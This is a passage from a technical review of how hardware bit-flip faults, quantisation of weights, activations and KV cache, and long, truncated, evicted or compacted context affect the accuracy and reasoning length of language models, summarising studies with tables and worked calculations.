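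They distinguished four types of failure: meaningless tokens, a switch to another language, faulty logic in otherwise normal text, and an answer that stops too early. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, faulty logic was the most common failure at low error rates. Language switches and early stops appeared at intermediate rates, and meaningless tokens were most common at high rates. Huang and colleagues had seen a single fault switch DeepSeek-7B-chat from English to Chinese. In programming tasks, faulty logic was the most common failure up to an error rate of 10⁻⁹, above which every corrupted output consisted of meaningless tokens.

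These figures are shares of the corrupted answers, not the probability that a fault corrupts an answer. At the lowest error rate, nearly nine in ten runs of a 7.6-billion-parameter model would contain no flipped bit. Some of the faulty logic at low error rates is therefore probably the ordinary error of small models on hard problems.

| Study | Faults in one run | What counts as a failure | Main result |
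|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One, of one or two bits | A lower benchmark score | Mean relative loss of 2.28% |
| Huang and colleagues | One, usually of one bit | Lower accuracy | Average losses of up to 5.01 percentage points |
| Chai and colleagues | One to eight | A crash or any changed token | 21.7% of runs with one fault, 85.6% with eight |
| Wen and colleagues | From none to millions of flips | A corrupted answer, sorted by type | Faulty logic at low error rates, meaningless tokens at high ones |

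### What makes a model more tolerant

Writing out a chain of thought appears to help models withstand faults, because a model that gives only the answer has no later steps in which to correct an error. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B the GSM8K problems twice, once with written steps and once with an instruction to output only the final number. With written steps, computation faults in the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged. Memory faults reduced it to around 90% of its normal level, which was still better than without the steps.

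The comparison favours the chain of thought in two ways. When the models reasoned, Sun and colleagues injected computation faults only into the reasoning, never into the final answer. They also injected one fault per answer, whatever its length, whereas on real hardware the number of transient faults grows with length. If a direct answer takes 4 tokens and a reasoned one takes 200, the reasoned answer will suffer 50 times as many faults during decode. For reasoning to be no more vulnerable overall, the model would have to recover from 98% of the faults that would have ruined a direct answer. The measured losses from computation faults were close enough to zero that the model may well recover that often, but the experiment was not precise enough to tell. In any case, models solve far more problems when they reason, so few users would give up the reasoning to avoid a rare fault.

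The decoding method can help in a similar way. Beam search tracks several candidate texts and finally chooses the one with the highest overall probability, so it can abandon a candidate that contains a corrupted token. With six candidates, it made two specialised models for translation and summarisation clearly more robust to computation faults than greedy decoding did. The improvement in general-purpose models was not statistically significant. Two candidates gave most of the benefit, and adding more mainly increased running time.

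Quantised models also tolerated flipped weight bits better. Sun and colleagues compared the BF16 version of Qwen2.5-7B with 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions. After two-bit memory faults, both quantised versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy, while the BF16 version, whose weights have exponent bits, did clearly worse. Among the floating-point formats, FP16 was the most robust and BF16 the least, a ranking Huang and colleagues also found. But Sun and colleagues tested the quantised models only on multiple-choice questions, and the scales that the integer weights share do not have the same advantage.

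This robustness has to be weighed against the accuracy lost to rounding when no fault occurs. Huang and colleagues converted only Phi's down-projections to 8-bit integers. On the science test, accuracy with a computation fault at the first token rose 1.25 points, from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without a fault fell 0.81 points, from 85.20% to 84.39%. The conversion would therefore raise average accuracy only if faults struck more than about 39% of answers. Operators have good reasons to quantise a model, such as saving memory and increasing speed, but these figures don't justify doing it to protect against rare faults.

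Adding worked examples to the prompt gave similar protection without the same drawback. After a computation fault at the first token, Phi scored 78.46% on the science test with no examples and 81.76% with ten, while its accuracy without faults stayed relatively stable. Huang and colleagues saw the same trend on other tasks but warn that very long prompts can reduce accuracy. They do not establish why examples help. Examples may make the model more certain of the expected answer format, so that it takes a larger disturbance to change the answer.

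### The disagreement over mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several alternative versions of its multi-layer perceptron, called experts. A small component called the router selects a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every token. The mixture might be more robust, because a fault in an unused expert does no harm.

Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, was more robust to memory faults than Phi-3.5-mini, a dense model from the same series. On two multiple-choice tests, a memory fault during prefill lowered the dense model's score by 1.4 points on the science test and 2.3 on BoolQ, while the mixture's score fell by 0.7 and 1.5. The two models were about equally robust to computation faults. Sun and colleagues, however, found their mixture slightly less robust than a dense model on multiple-choice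 questions and more robust on translation and question answering.

The two explanations conflict over how many experts a prompt uses. Huang and colleagues state that only 20 to 30% of the experts are active on their tests, so most faults land in weights that the model never uses. Sun and colleagues point out that the router selects experts separately for each token. Their model used two of eight experts per token, so a faulty expert would directly affect about a quarter of the prompt's tokens, and the error could then change the router's selections in later layers. If the selections were independent, a 20-token prompt would have only about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of avoiding a given expert. Unused experts can therefore protect a model only if the router selects mostly the same few experts for all the tokens in a prompt.

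When a model writes an answer, most of the computation after prefill processes one token at a time. Each new token has a good chance of bypassing the faulty expert, and Sun and colleagues use this to explain the mixture-of-experts model's advantage on written answers.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the architecture. Phi-3.5-MoE has 41.9 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as its dense counterpart, and scores higher on both tests when no fault is injected. Sun and colleagues used a community-made mixture-of-experts model based on Llama 3.2. They also flipped two bits per memory fault, while Huang and colleagues flipped one. The Phi comparison is probably fairer because both models come from the same developer.

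Both groups agree that the router is a weak point. When Sun and colleagues injected memory faults only into routers during a translation task, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials. At least one output token also changed in 47.4% of those trials, yet the two measures of translation quality fell by only about 2%. The router holds less than 0.1% of a model's weights, according to Huang and colleagues, so a random fault rarely hits it, but an attacker could target it deliberately.

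### Gaps in the evidence

All these losses apply only when a fault occurs. The expected harm is the loss multiplied by the probability of a fault. For example, if one answer in a million had a fault, a mean relative loss of 2.28% per fault would lower the overall score by about two parts in 100 million. The experiments do not measure that probability, which depends on real hardware. Experiments that inject one fault per answer also provide little evidence about defective devices, whose faults recur.

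The software experiments generally treat every weight or value in the chosen component as equally likely to fail. Real faults can cluster in particular circuits, and some parts of a chip have better protection than others. If faults mostly hit the high-order bits, as Xie and colleagues assume for errors caused by signals that arrive too late, the average loss would be much larger than if every bit were equally likely to flip.

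Sun et al. and Huang et al. mostly used greedy decoding because its output is repeatable, which let them attribute any difference to the fault. Many deployed services instead sample their tokens, so two runs can differ even without a fault. Researchers would need many more trials to separate the effect of a fault from this variation. It is unclear whether faults do more or less harm under sampling.

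The models are also small and, as of late 2026, old. Huang and colleagues' three main models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-2 is older. The results also do not show how fault tolerance changes with model size. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend on multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Chai and colleagues found fewer abnormal outcomes overall in the larger model of each family they tested, but the larger models were less reliable on the GSM8K problem. Outside researchers cannot inject faults into the leading commercial models because they have no access to the weights.

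Long reasoning has received little attention. GSM8K solutions are only a few steps long, while reasoning models can write thousands of tokens. The most relevant results available are from the AIME experiments by Wen and colleagues, which used three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Bit flips in the attention components and multi-layer perceptrons reduced accuracy earliest, and flips in the table that converts tokens to vectors reduced it last. However, the experiments used only 30 problems and ten trials per setting, and they do not show how the harm from a single fault depends on the length of the chain of thought. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (October 2026) studies hardware faults in AI agents.

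## Comparisons of full and reduced precision on reasoning benchmarks

To measure the effect of rounding, researchers compare a model, usually run in BF16, with a copy that uses fewer bits per number. Both versions get the same problems, prompts, sampling settings and length limit, so any difference in score beyond chance comes from the precision.

The reduced-precision copy of a model can have rounded weights, activations or KV cache, and experiments treat these separately because each saves something different. Rounding the weights shrinks the model and reduces the data that the chip must read for every token. Rounding the activations as well lets the chip multiply in a lower-precision format, which takes less compute. The KV cache grows with the text, so compressing it matters most for long inputs and long chains of thought.

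### What each bit width costs

Liu and colleagues compared full and reduced precision in seven reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Six were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, a process called distillation. The seventh, QwQ-32B, was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME-120, a set of 120 competition problems from 2022 to 2025. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

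The table gives the change in mean accuracy across the five benchmarks, in percentage points, for the distilled Qwen models. Each entry is the best result among the methods Liu and colleagues tried.

| What is rounded | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and cache to 8 bits | +0.96 | +0.88 | +1.03 | +0.64 |
| Weights to 4 bits | −1.36 | +0.57 | −1.59 | −0.82 |
| Weights to 3 bits | −10.65 | −4.46 | −2.79 | −3.23 |
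| Cache to 4 bits | −1.30 | −1.71 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Cache to 3 bits | −11.04 | −5.01 | −1.89 | −2.19 |
| Weights, activations and cache to 4 bits | −10.33 | −10.36 | −4.46 | −2.33 |

All four 8-bit models scored higher than their originals. Rounding is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics, so the gains are probably due to chance, amplified by picking the best method after seeing the scores. With FlatQuant alone, the 8-bit scores changed by between −1.28 and +0.88 points.

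Liu and colleagues call a loss of up to one point "lossless" and describe 4-bit weights as nearly lossless. With AWQ, the method they recommend for quantising weights, three of the four Qwen models lost more than one point. The distilled Llama models lost 3.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 2.6 at 70 billion. 4-bit weights are therefore better described as causing a small loss. At 3 bits, every model in the table scores clearly lower.

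Small models generally lost more points when quantised. This favours quantising a large model over running a small one in full precision when memory is limited. A 32-billion-parameter model with 3-bit weights takes up about 14.5 GB, as much as the 7-billion-parameter model in BF16, but scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. Larger models did not always lose less, however. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost at least 7.2 points with 3-bit weights, more than twice as much as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

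Quantisation also reduced accuracy more on harder problems. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost nothing on GSM8K, 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 4.2 points on AIME-120. The AIME-120 loss amounts to only five problems out of 120, but losses also grew with difficulty within MATH-500. Hard problems need longer solutions and are closer to the limit of the model's ability, so a slight loss of ability is more likely to change the result.

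Quantisation can damage a model's reasoning while barely affecting its scores on tests that need little reasoning. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on both kinds of task. With 3-bit AWQ weights, Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost an average of 26.8 points on six reasoning benchmarks but only 3.3 on three general ones, which covered common sense and broad knowledge. In a separate test of multi-step tool use, 3-bit GPTQ weights reduced the same model's accuracy from 52.1% to 31.4%. The average number of tool calls barely changed, from 7.56 to 7.36, so an operator who monitored only that number would have seen little sign of the lost accuracy.

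### Why the same bit width gives different scores

The loss of accuracy depends on the quantisation method and the model as well as the number of bits. When Liu and colleagues rounded the key-value cache of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4 bits, the model averaged 61.6% with a simplified version of the KVQuant method and 6.3% with QuaRot. The keys in this model include very large constant offsets. KVQuant can round the keys before the model adds these offsets, whereas QuaRot has to round the sum. On the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which don't have this problem, QuaRot did better than KVQuant at 3 bits.

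Newer quantisation methods still differ widely in accuracy. In *CodeQuant2* (2026), Qwen3-8B quantised to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations scored 52.1% on the 2025 AIME problems using an earlier method, CodeQuant, and 61.3% using its successor.

GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, called calibration data, to adjust their rounding, and the choice of text can matter as much as the choice of method. Liu and colleagues used GPTQ to round the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits. Mean accuracy was 28.3% when they calibrated on Wikipedia text and 38.1% when they calibrated on model-generated mathematical reasoning. With AWQ, the same change raised accuracy less, from 32.8% to 34.6%. Lian and colleagues found a larger effect with 3-bit GPTQ on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, where replacing Wikipedia text with mathematical reasoning raised average accuracy from 28% to 65%. Some of the harm that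 researchers attribute to low precision may therefore come from calibrating on the wrong kind of text.

How a model learned to reason might matter too, though the evidence is weak. Liu and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, is more fragile than the distilled Qwen model of the same size. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME-120 and the distilled model lost 10. However, in their full results for 3-bit GPTQ, QwQ-32B lost only 0.8 points and the distilled model lost 4.2. QwQ-32B also lost less on average when FlatQuant reduced everything to 4 bits. The comparison covers one model of each kind, and which model loses more depends on the quantisation method, so it cannot show that reinforcement learning makes models fragile.

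Which model family tolerates quantisation better depends on the setting. On AIME-120, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 15 points with 3-bit weights, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 19. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, the Qwen model lost 20 points and the Llama model about 12.

### Longer reasoning after quantisation

Quantised models might need more steps to reach the same answers. Liu and colleagues found no increase in output length under mild quantisation, but outputs were longer at lower precision, especially in small models. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in five of the same models.

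Their most extreme case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 3-bit AWQ weights. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, while its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, the same model scored 71.6% and used 6,800 tokens. Some of this gap comes from the calibration data, because Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on mathematical reasoning and AWQ on general text. When Liu and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on Wikipedia text, it scored only 49.4% on the same benchmark.

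One MATH-500 problem asks for the largest eight-digit number in base 2, written in base 10. The BF16 model answered 255 after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ model also worked out 255, but then kept generating alternative readings of "eight-digit" and never gave a final answer.

To find out how common such cases were, Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the model's wrong answers on MATH-500, after adjusting the instructions until its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as overthinking if the correct solution appeared in the chain of thought but the model did not give it as the final answer. The BF16 model made 72 errors, 19 of them from overthinking. The 3-bit AWQ model made 265, 139 of them from overthinking. Other errors rose from 53 to 126, so rounding also made the model worse at finding the solution.

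To trace the cause, Lotfi and colleagues gave the original and quantised models identical text up to each point and compared their probabilities for the next token. They measured the difference as

D = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original and the quantised model assign to token v. D is zero if the two models agree completely. It was largest on average at points where the quantised model picked words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest for digits and mathematical symbols.

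Their explanation is that rounding has the most effect where the original model is already uncertain. If "Wait" is tied with its only competing token and rounding raises its relative score by 1, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. If "Wait" starts 6 behind, the same change raises its probability only from 0.2% to 0.7%. Hesitation words are two to four times more likely to be among the 20 most likely tokens at uncertain points than elsewhere. Rounding can therefore make the model more likely to check its work again while leaving the arithmetic mostly intact.

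The measurements fit this account. The correlation between D and the original model's uncertainty was 0.92, although some correlation is expected, since a nearly certain prediction leaves little probability to shift. Lotfi and colleagues say that the argument explains one type of failure, not all the damage from quantisation. It does not explain the results for the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose mean accuracy fell by 14.5 points with 3-bit AWQ weights, although its reasoning became only 5% longer.

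### Whether the extra reasoning helps

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether the additional text was useful by making hesitation words less likely. At every step, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the scores of 50 tokens, including "Wait", "maybe" and "However". In the 3-bit AWQ model, the best penalty raised MATH-500 accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2% and shortened the average chain of thought from 23,400 to 12,900 tokens. Overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58.

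Lotfi and colleagues' control tests support a causal link. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Penalising the tokens on which the two models agreed most, mainly mathematical ones, lengthened the reasoning by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5%. Making hesitation words more likely lengthened the reasoning by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34%.

However, the penalty recovered only 14.2 of the 38.6 points that the 3-bit model had lost on MATH-500. It also tended to help the BF16 models, so part of the benefit is unrelated to quantisation. Lotfi and colleagues chose the best of eight penalty strengths after seeing the results, so the reported accuracy gains are somewhat too large. The evidence that the penalty shortens reasoning is stronger, since every strength reduced the average length for the 1.5-billion-parameter model by at least 12%.

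Other tests suggest that some of the longer reasoning is useful. Lian and colleagues asked for shorter reasoning on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. An instruction not to restate earlier text cut the reasoning of a 4-bit Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 30% but lowered its accuracy from 90% to 81%. At 3 bits, all three instructions they tried lowered accuracy by between 5 and 11 points. Liu and colleagues found that making quantised models reason for longer raised their scores up to a point, though by less than it raised those of the BF16 models. A general instruction to be brief probably removes useful steps along with the repetition, whereas the penalty acts mainly on the words that introduce new doubts.

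### What longer answers do to the saving

Quantisation reduces the time needed to generate each token, but the time to solve a problem also depends on how many tokens the model generates. If a quantised model generates tokens s times as fast and needs r times as many, its time per problem changes by a factor of r / s.

Lian and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.4 times for 4-bit weights. Averaged over six benchmarks, 4-bit AWQ lengthened the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 8.2% and barely changed its accuracy. At a speed-up of 1.3, each problem would take 1.082 / 1.3, or 83%, of the original time, so most of the saving would remain. But on BBH, a mixed set of multi-step reasoning tasks, a 4-bit version of the same model took 292 seconds, compared with 285 in BF16.

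A model also uses tokens on wrong answers, so dividing the average number of tokens per problem by the accuracy gives the tokens used per correct answer. The table gives this figure for two of the distilled Qwen models on MATH-500, based on the results of Lotfi and colleagues. The last column shows how much faster the quantised model must generate each token to match the original's time per correct answer.

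| Model and weights | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Tokens per correct answer | Speed-up needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BF16 | 85.6% | 5,156 | 6,000 | – |
| 1.5B, 4-bit AWQ | 83.0% | 6,321 | 7,600 | 1.26 |
| 1.5B, 3-bit AWQ | 47.0% | 23,444 | 49,900 | 8.3 |
| 14B, BF16 | 94.6% | 3,735 | 3,900 | – |
| 14B, 4-bit AWQ | 95.0% | 3,626 | 3,800 | none |
| 14B, 3-bit AWQ | 93.0% | 4,277 | 4,600 | 1.16 |

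Running the small model at 3 bits cannot save time. Even if a chip spent all its time reading weights, going from 16 bits to 3 could make it at most 16 / 3, or 5.3, times faster. At 4 bits, the small model takes about as long as it does at 16 bits, while the larger model keeps the full time saving.

Longer reasoning also affects other users of the same server, because each request occupies memory until it finishes. Lian and colleagues found that 10% longer reasoning on a busy server running Qwen3-30B increased the 90th-percentile wait for the first visible text from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds. The server completed about 15% fewer requests per second.

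### Compressing the cache to 2 bits

The cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Kitty* that serving 32 requests of 128,000 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than 1.2 terabytes of cache, nearly ten times the size of the weights.

The starting point was KIVI, an existing method that gives the keys one scale per channel and the values one scale per token. A channel is one position in the vector across many tokens. At 4 bits, KIVI kept Qwen3-8B close to its full-precision accuracy. At 2 bits, which allow only four different numbers per scale, the average over four benchmarks fell by 15.8 points, and the score on a set of algebra problems fell from 88.3% to 47.3%.

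Xia and colleagues recovered most of this loss in two steps. They began by keeping the first 32 tokens in 16 bits, because models tend to give these tokens unusually large shares of attention. This alone raised the algebra score to 74.9%. They then tested whether the cache's keys or values needed more precision. Storing the keys in 4 bits and the values in 2 gave 87.9%, while the reverse gave 82.5%. Precision probably matters more for keys because they determine which earlier tokens receive attention, so an error in a key can direct attention to the wrong part of the text.

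The keys also have a few channels with much larger values than the rest, and rounding those causes most of the error in the attention shares. Kitty therefore ranks the channels by average magnitude as the model runs, and stores the top 12.5% with 4 bits and the others with 2. The keys then take 2.25 bits per value on average, not counting the scales. The average loss on Qwen3-8B fell to 2.2 points, and to 1.0 when Kitty kept 25% of the channels at 4 bits.

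Most of these tests limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Xia and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.8% with a 16-bit cache, 54.7% with 2-bit KIVI and 65.2% with Kitty. Kitty therefore also worked for long reasoning, but it lost somewhat more accuracy than in the shorter tests.

### Quantisation with long inputs

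Small errors in attention can matter more when the input is long, because the model has to find the relevant passage in more text. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports a test of a simple 4-bit cache on Qwen3-8B. On questions about a text of 4,000 tokens, the model answered 73% correctly with a 16-bit cache and 43% with the 4-bit cache. At 8,000 tokens, it answered 60% and 16% correctly. On a task that required following changes to variables throughout the text, the 4-bit cache reduced its score from 100% to 23% at 4,000 tokens and from 100% to 20% at 8,000.

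The simple version scales each token's vector by its largest entry, so the large key channels make the rounding of all the others coarser. This probably explains why it did worse than KIVI, which was nearly lossless at 4 bits on the same model. A better method in the same paper as the simple version, at 4.89 bits per value, stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit cache on the questions and matched it on the variables.

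Rounding the weights can also harm performance on long inputs. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of which was a reasoning model in the current sense. The main tasks were to find items hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens and to judge claims about whole novels. Other tasks required longer written answers.

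Across all tasks, 8-bit methods lost less than one point on average. With 4-bit weights, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7, and BNB-nf4, the default 4-bit format in some widely used software, 6.9. Losses on retrieval tasks grew with input length and were often larger in languages other than English. An average over models can be a poor guide to a particular model. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-70B with BNB-nf4 lost 59 points on a multilingual retrieval test, while Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6 on the same test with the same format.

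The results on novels are less informative about reasoning because the models averaged only about 30% even in full precision, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Random guessing would score 25%, since the models had to judge both a true and a false claim correctly. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the encoding of token positions may build up over long texts, but they did not test this explanation.

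### Models trained for low precision

All the methods so far round a model after it has been trained. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding as training continues, so the weights can settle on values that still work with few bits. This takes more computation, but it optimises the model's output instead of the error in each layer.

Lian and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen3-4B-Thinking at 3 bits. The model averaged 68% accuracy with 9,500 tokens of reasoning, compared with 73% and 8,500 tokens in BF16. The best result from rounding after training was 65% with about 12,000 tokens. The method therefore removed much of the extra length but only part of the accuracy loss.

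The choice of training text affects a quantised model's reasoning, as the choice of calibration text does for rounding. *Right On Q* (2026) compares 2-bit versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained on a fixed set of answers with one trained on its own answers. The versions trained on fixed answers both repeated a sentence or calculation over and over and got the answer wrong on 11.4% to 54.0% of MATH-500 questions. The version trained on its own answers did so on 2.4%, and the full-precision model never did. One plausible reason is that a model trained only on fixed answers gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes.

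Such training can preserve much of a model's reasoning ability even at about 2 bits. In *ThinkBit* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B with at most 2.6 bits per parameter scored 92.2% on MATH-500 and 46.9% on AIME problems. A low-bit model of the same size from the company PrismML scored 83.7% and 24.4%. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter versions, PrismML's model kept more of its ability on non-reasoning tests but scored only 46.4% on MATH-500, compared with 73.0% for the *ThinkBit* model. This is further evidence that general benchmarks are a poor way to choose a low-precision model for reasoning.

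### Noise, averages and untested models

Many of the differences in these comparisons are small relative to chance variation. Xia and colleagues repeated each test 3 to 10 times. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, Qwen3-8B averaged 71.7% with a 16-bit cache, but a single run could differ from that average by as much as 15 points. The 2-bit KIVI cache lowered the score on the same problems by 14.7 points. This loss is unlikely to be chance, because other models and benchmarks showed similar losses, but a difference of two or three points on a single AIME exam is very weak evidence of a real effect.

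Problems with the test itself can also distort a comparison. Lian and colleagues used 100 questions from most benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, their BF16 version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 15% of the problems, while one 3-bit version solved 34%. Coarser weights are unlikely to have doubled the model's programming ability. In the same tests, Phi-4 scored zero in BF16 because of a mismatch in the answer format, so formatting may have affected the Qwen scores too.

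A model's average score can stay nearly the same while its score on one benchmark falls. The distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 0.56 points on average when quantised to 8 bits with SmoothQuant, which is lossless by Liu and colleagues' definition. Its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 50.5% to 43.9%, or 13 questions out of 198, while its scores on AIME-120 and MATH-500 rose. Individual answers could also change even if every benchmark score stayed the same.

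As with fault injection, outside researchers can test only models whose weights are public, and the largest model in these comparisons has 72 billion parameters. Quantisation usually harmed larger models less, which suggests that the leading commercial systems might tolerate it well. But it badly harmed the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so untested models cannot be assumed to tolerate it.

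## Experiments with long, cut and summarised context

In some experiments, researchers change how much of the earlier text a model can use. This matters most for agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly requesting an action, such as a web search or a change to a file, and receiving the result. Every request and result adds text, so a long task can outgrow the context window.

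### One fact under four conditions

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a shop's accounting software and mentions in the first message that the database stores prices in cents. Hours later, the agent has to write the code that prints invoices. In this example, "context loss" can mean four different things.

| Condition | What happens to the sentence about cents | Where the agent can still find the fact |
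|---|---|---|
| Long input | It stays in the context, among a great deal of other text | In the context, if attention gives the sentence enough weight |
| Truncation | The application deletes it along with the oldest messages | In a file |
| KV-cache eviction | It stays in the transcript, but the server deletes its keys and values | In a file, or indirectly in later tokens that drew on it |
| Compaction | A summary replaces it, and may omit or distort it | In the summary or in a file |

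The fact that prices are in cents might be in a file, such as the database's documentation or code the agent has already written that divides prices by 100. The agent also has to open that file, and it may not if nothing in its context suggests that the unit matters. If the user mentioned the cents only in conversation and nobody saved the conversation, no file will contain the fact.

Eviction is especially hard to notice, because the transcript still looks complete.

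### Long inputs that still fit

Early research on long inputs mostly tested whether a model could find a piece of information. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models underused information in the middle of the input. Du and colleagues (2025) showed that a long input could lower accuracy even when the model retrieved the relevant text perfectly.

Newer tests keep the problem the same and change only the surrounding text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, each once alone and once after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays.

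| Model | Olympiad accuracy, problem alone | Olympiad accuracy after the plays | Change in reasoning tokens | Change on GPQA-Diamond, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% | −3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% | −20.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% | −3.6 |

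The problem came last, directly after the plays, so the models did not have to search for it. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, they found brief remarks that the plays were irrelevant and no sign that the model had misunderstood the task.

With irrelevant text in the input, the model mainly did less checking. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after it. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text in the input, and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The preceding reasoning was identical, so the inserted text must have caused the difference. In experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, coarse rounding had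 the opposite effect.

The losses were mostly on medium and hard problems, presumably because first answers to easy problems seldom need correcting. Shorter reasoning did not always lower scores much. In another test, where the models had to solve an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA-Diamond and lost only 0.9 points, while Kimi K2 Thinking used 58% fewer and lost 8.4. Prompting and extra training did little to make the models more robust to irrelevant text.

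Longer problems are often harder, so experiments need to separate length from difficulty. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) does this with logic puzzles. In the original puzzles, the context contained only the statements that the proof needed, so context length and proof depth had a correlation of 0.97. In a second version, all questions about a puzzle shared one context. Accuracy on questions of depth zero fell from 99.1% to 85.5% as the median context grew from 133 to 2,604 tokens. At a fixed context length, accuracy also fell as proof depth increased. A context of 2,604 tokens is very short by current standards, so the drop at depth zero may have happened because the extra statements closely resemble the relevant ones.

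Benchmarks that don't separate the effect of context length from other effects are harder to interpret. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their input, reports that every model scored lower on longer contexts. But its longer contexts contain more to learn, which could also explain the lower scores.

Recent models still lose accuracy when irrelevant text surrounds a problem, though the loss ranges from nothing to 21 points depending on the model and the test. Rodionov and colleagues did not test whether these models still neglect the middle of an input, because they always put the problem last.

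### Dropping old text

If an application deletes the oldest messages, it deletes the sentence about cents first. Agent software often deletes more selectively, keeping the user's messages and removing old tool outputs, such as web page contents or command results. An agent can often rerun a command to replace lost output, but it cannot make the user repeat an instruction.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison by Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025), in which an agent fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The agent fixed about as many bugs when old tool outputs were replaced with a placeholder as it did with summaries, and the placeholder method cost less. However, the original task always stayed in the context, and the runs were fairly short.

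Removing old text can improve performance. Anthropic reports that clearing old tool results improved its agents' performance on an internal search test by 29%. The test is not public, but the result is consistent with evidence that irrelevant text can harm reasoning.

### Evicting entries from the KV cache

Eviction limits the memory that each request occupies. For Llama-3.1-8B, a cap of 4,096 tokens keeps the cache at about 0.5 GB however long the answer becomes. The server has to decide which tokens to keep. In the tests described in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), the cache first grows to a fixed capacity. Every 128 steps, the software then gives each stored token a score and deletes the entries with the lowest scores. One simple rule scores tokens by how recent they are:

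score of token i = 1 / (t − i + 1)

where t is the current position. If the sentence about cents is at token 50 and the agent has reached token 20,000, its score is 1/19,951, so it would have disappeared long ago.

Ai, He and Guo (2026), in *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, compared ten eviction methods, which use several other rules:

- StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens and the first few.
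- SnapKV keeps the tokens that received the most attention from a window of recent tokens.
- ChunkKV keeps or deletes whole passages, so that it does not break up a sentence.
- LagKV and R-KV look for tokens that repeat information available elsewhere in the cache.

All these rules estimate a token's future importance from the text so far. While the agent repairs the login page, for example, few tokens attend to the sentence about cents, so an attention-based rule may delete it just before the agent starts on the invoices. Some methods, including the original SnapKV, compress the prompt once after prefill, so they help little with a reasoning model, which generates most of its text during decode.

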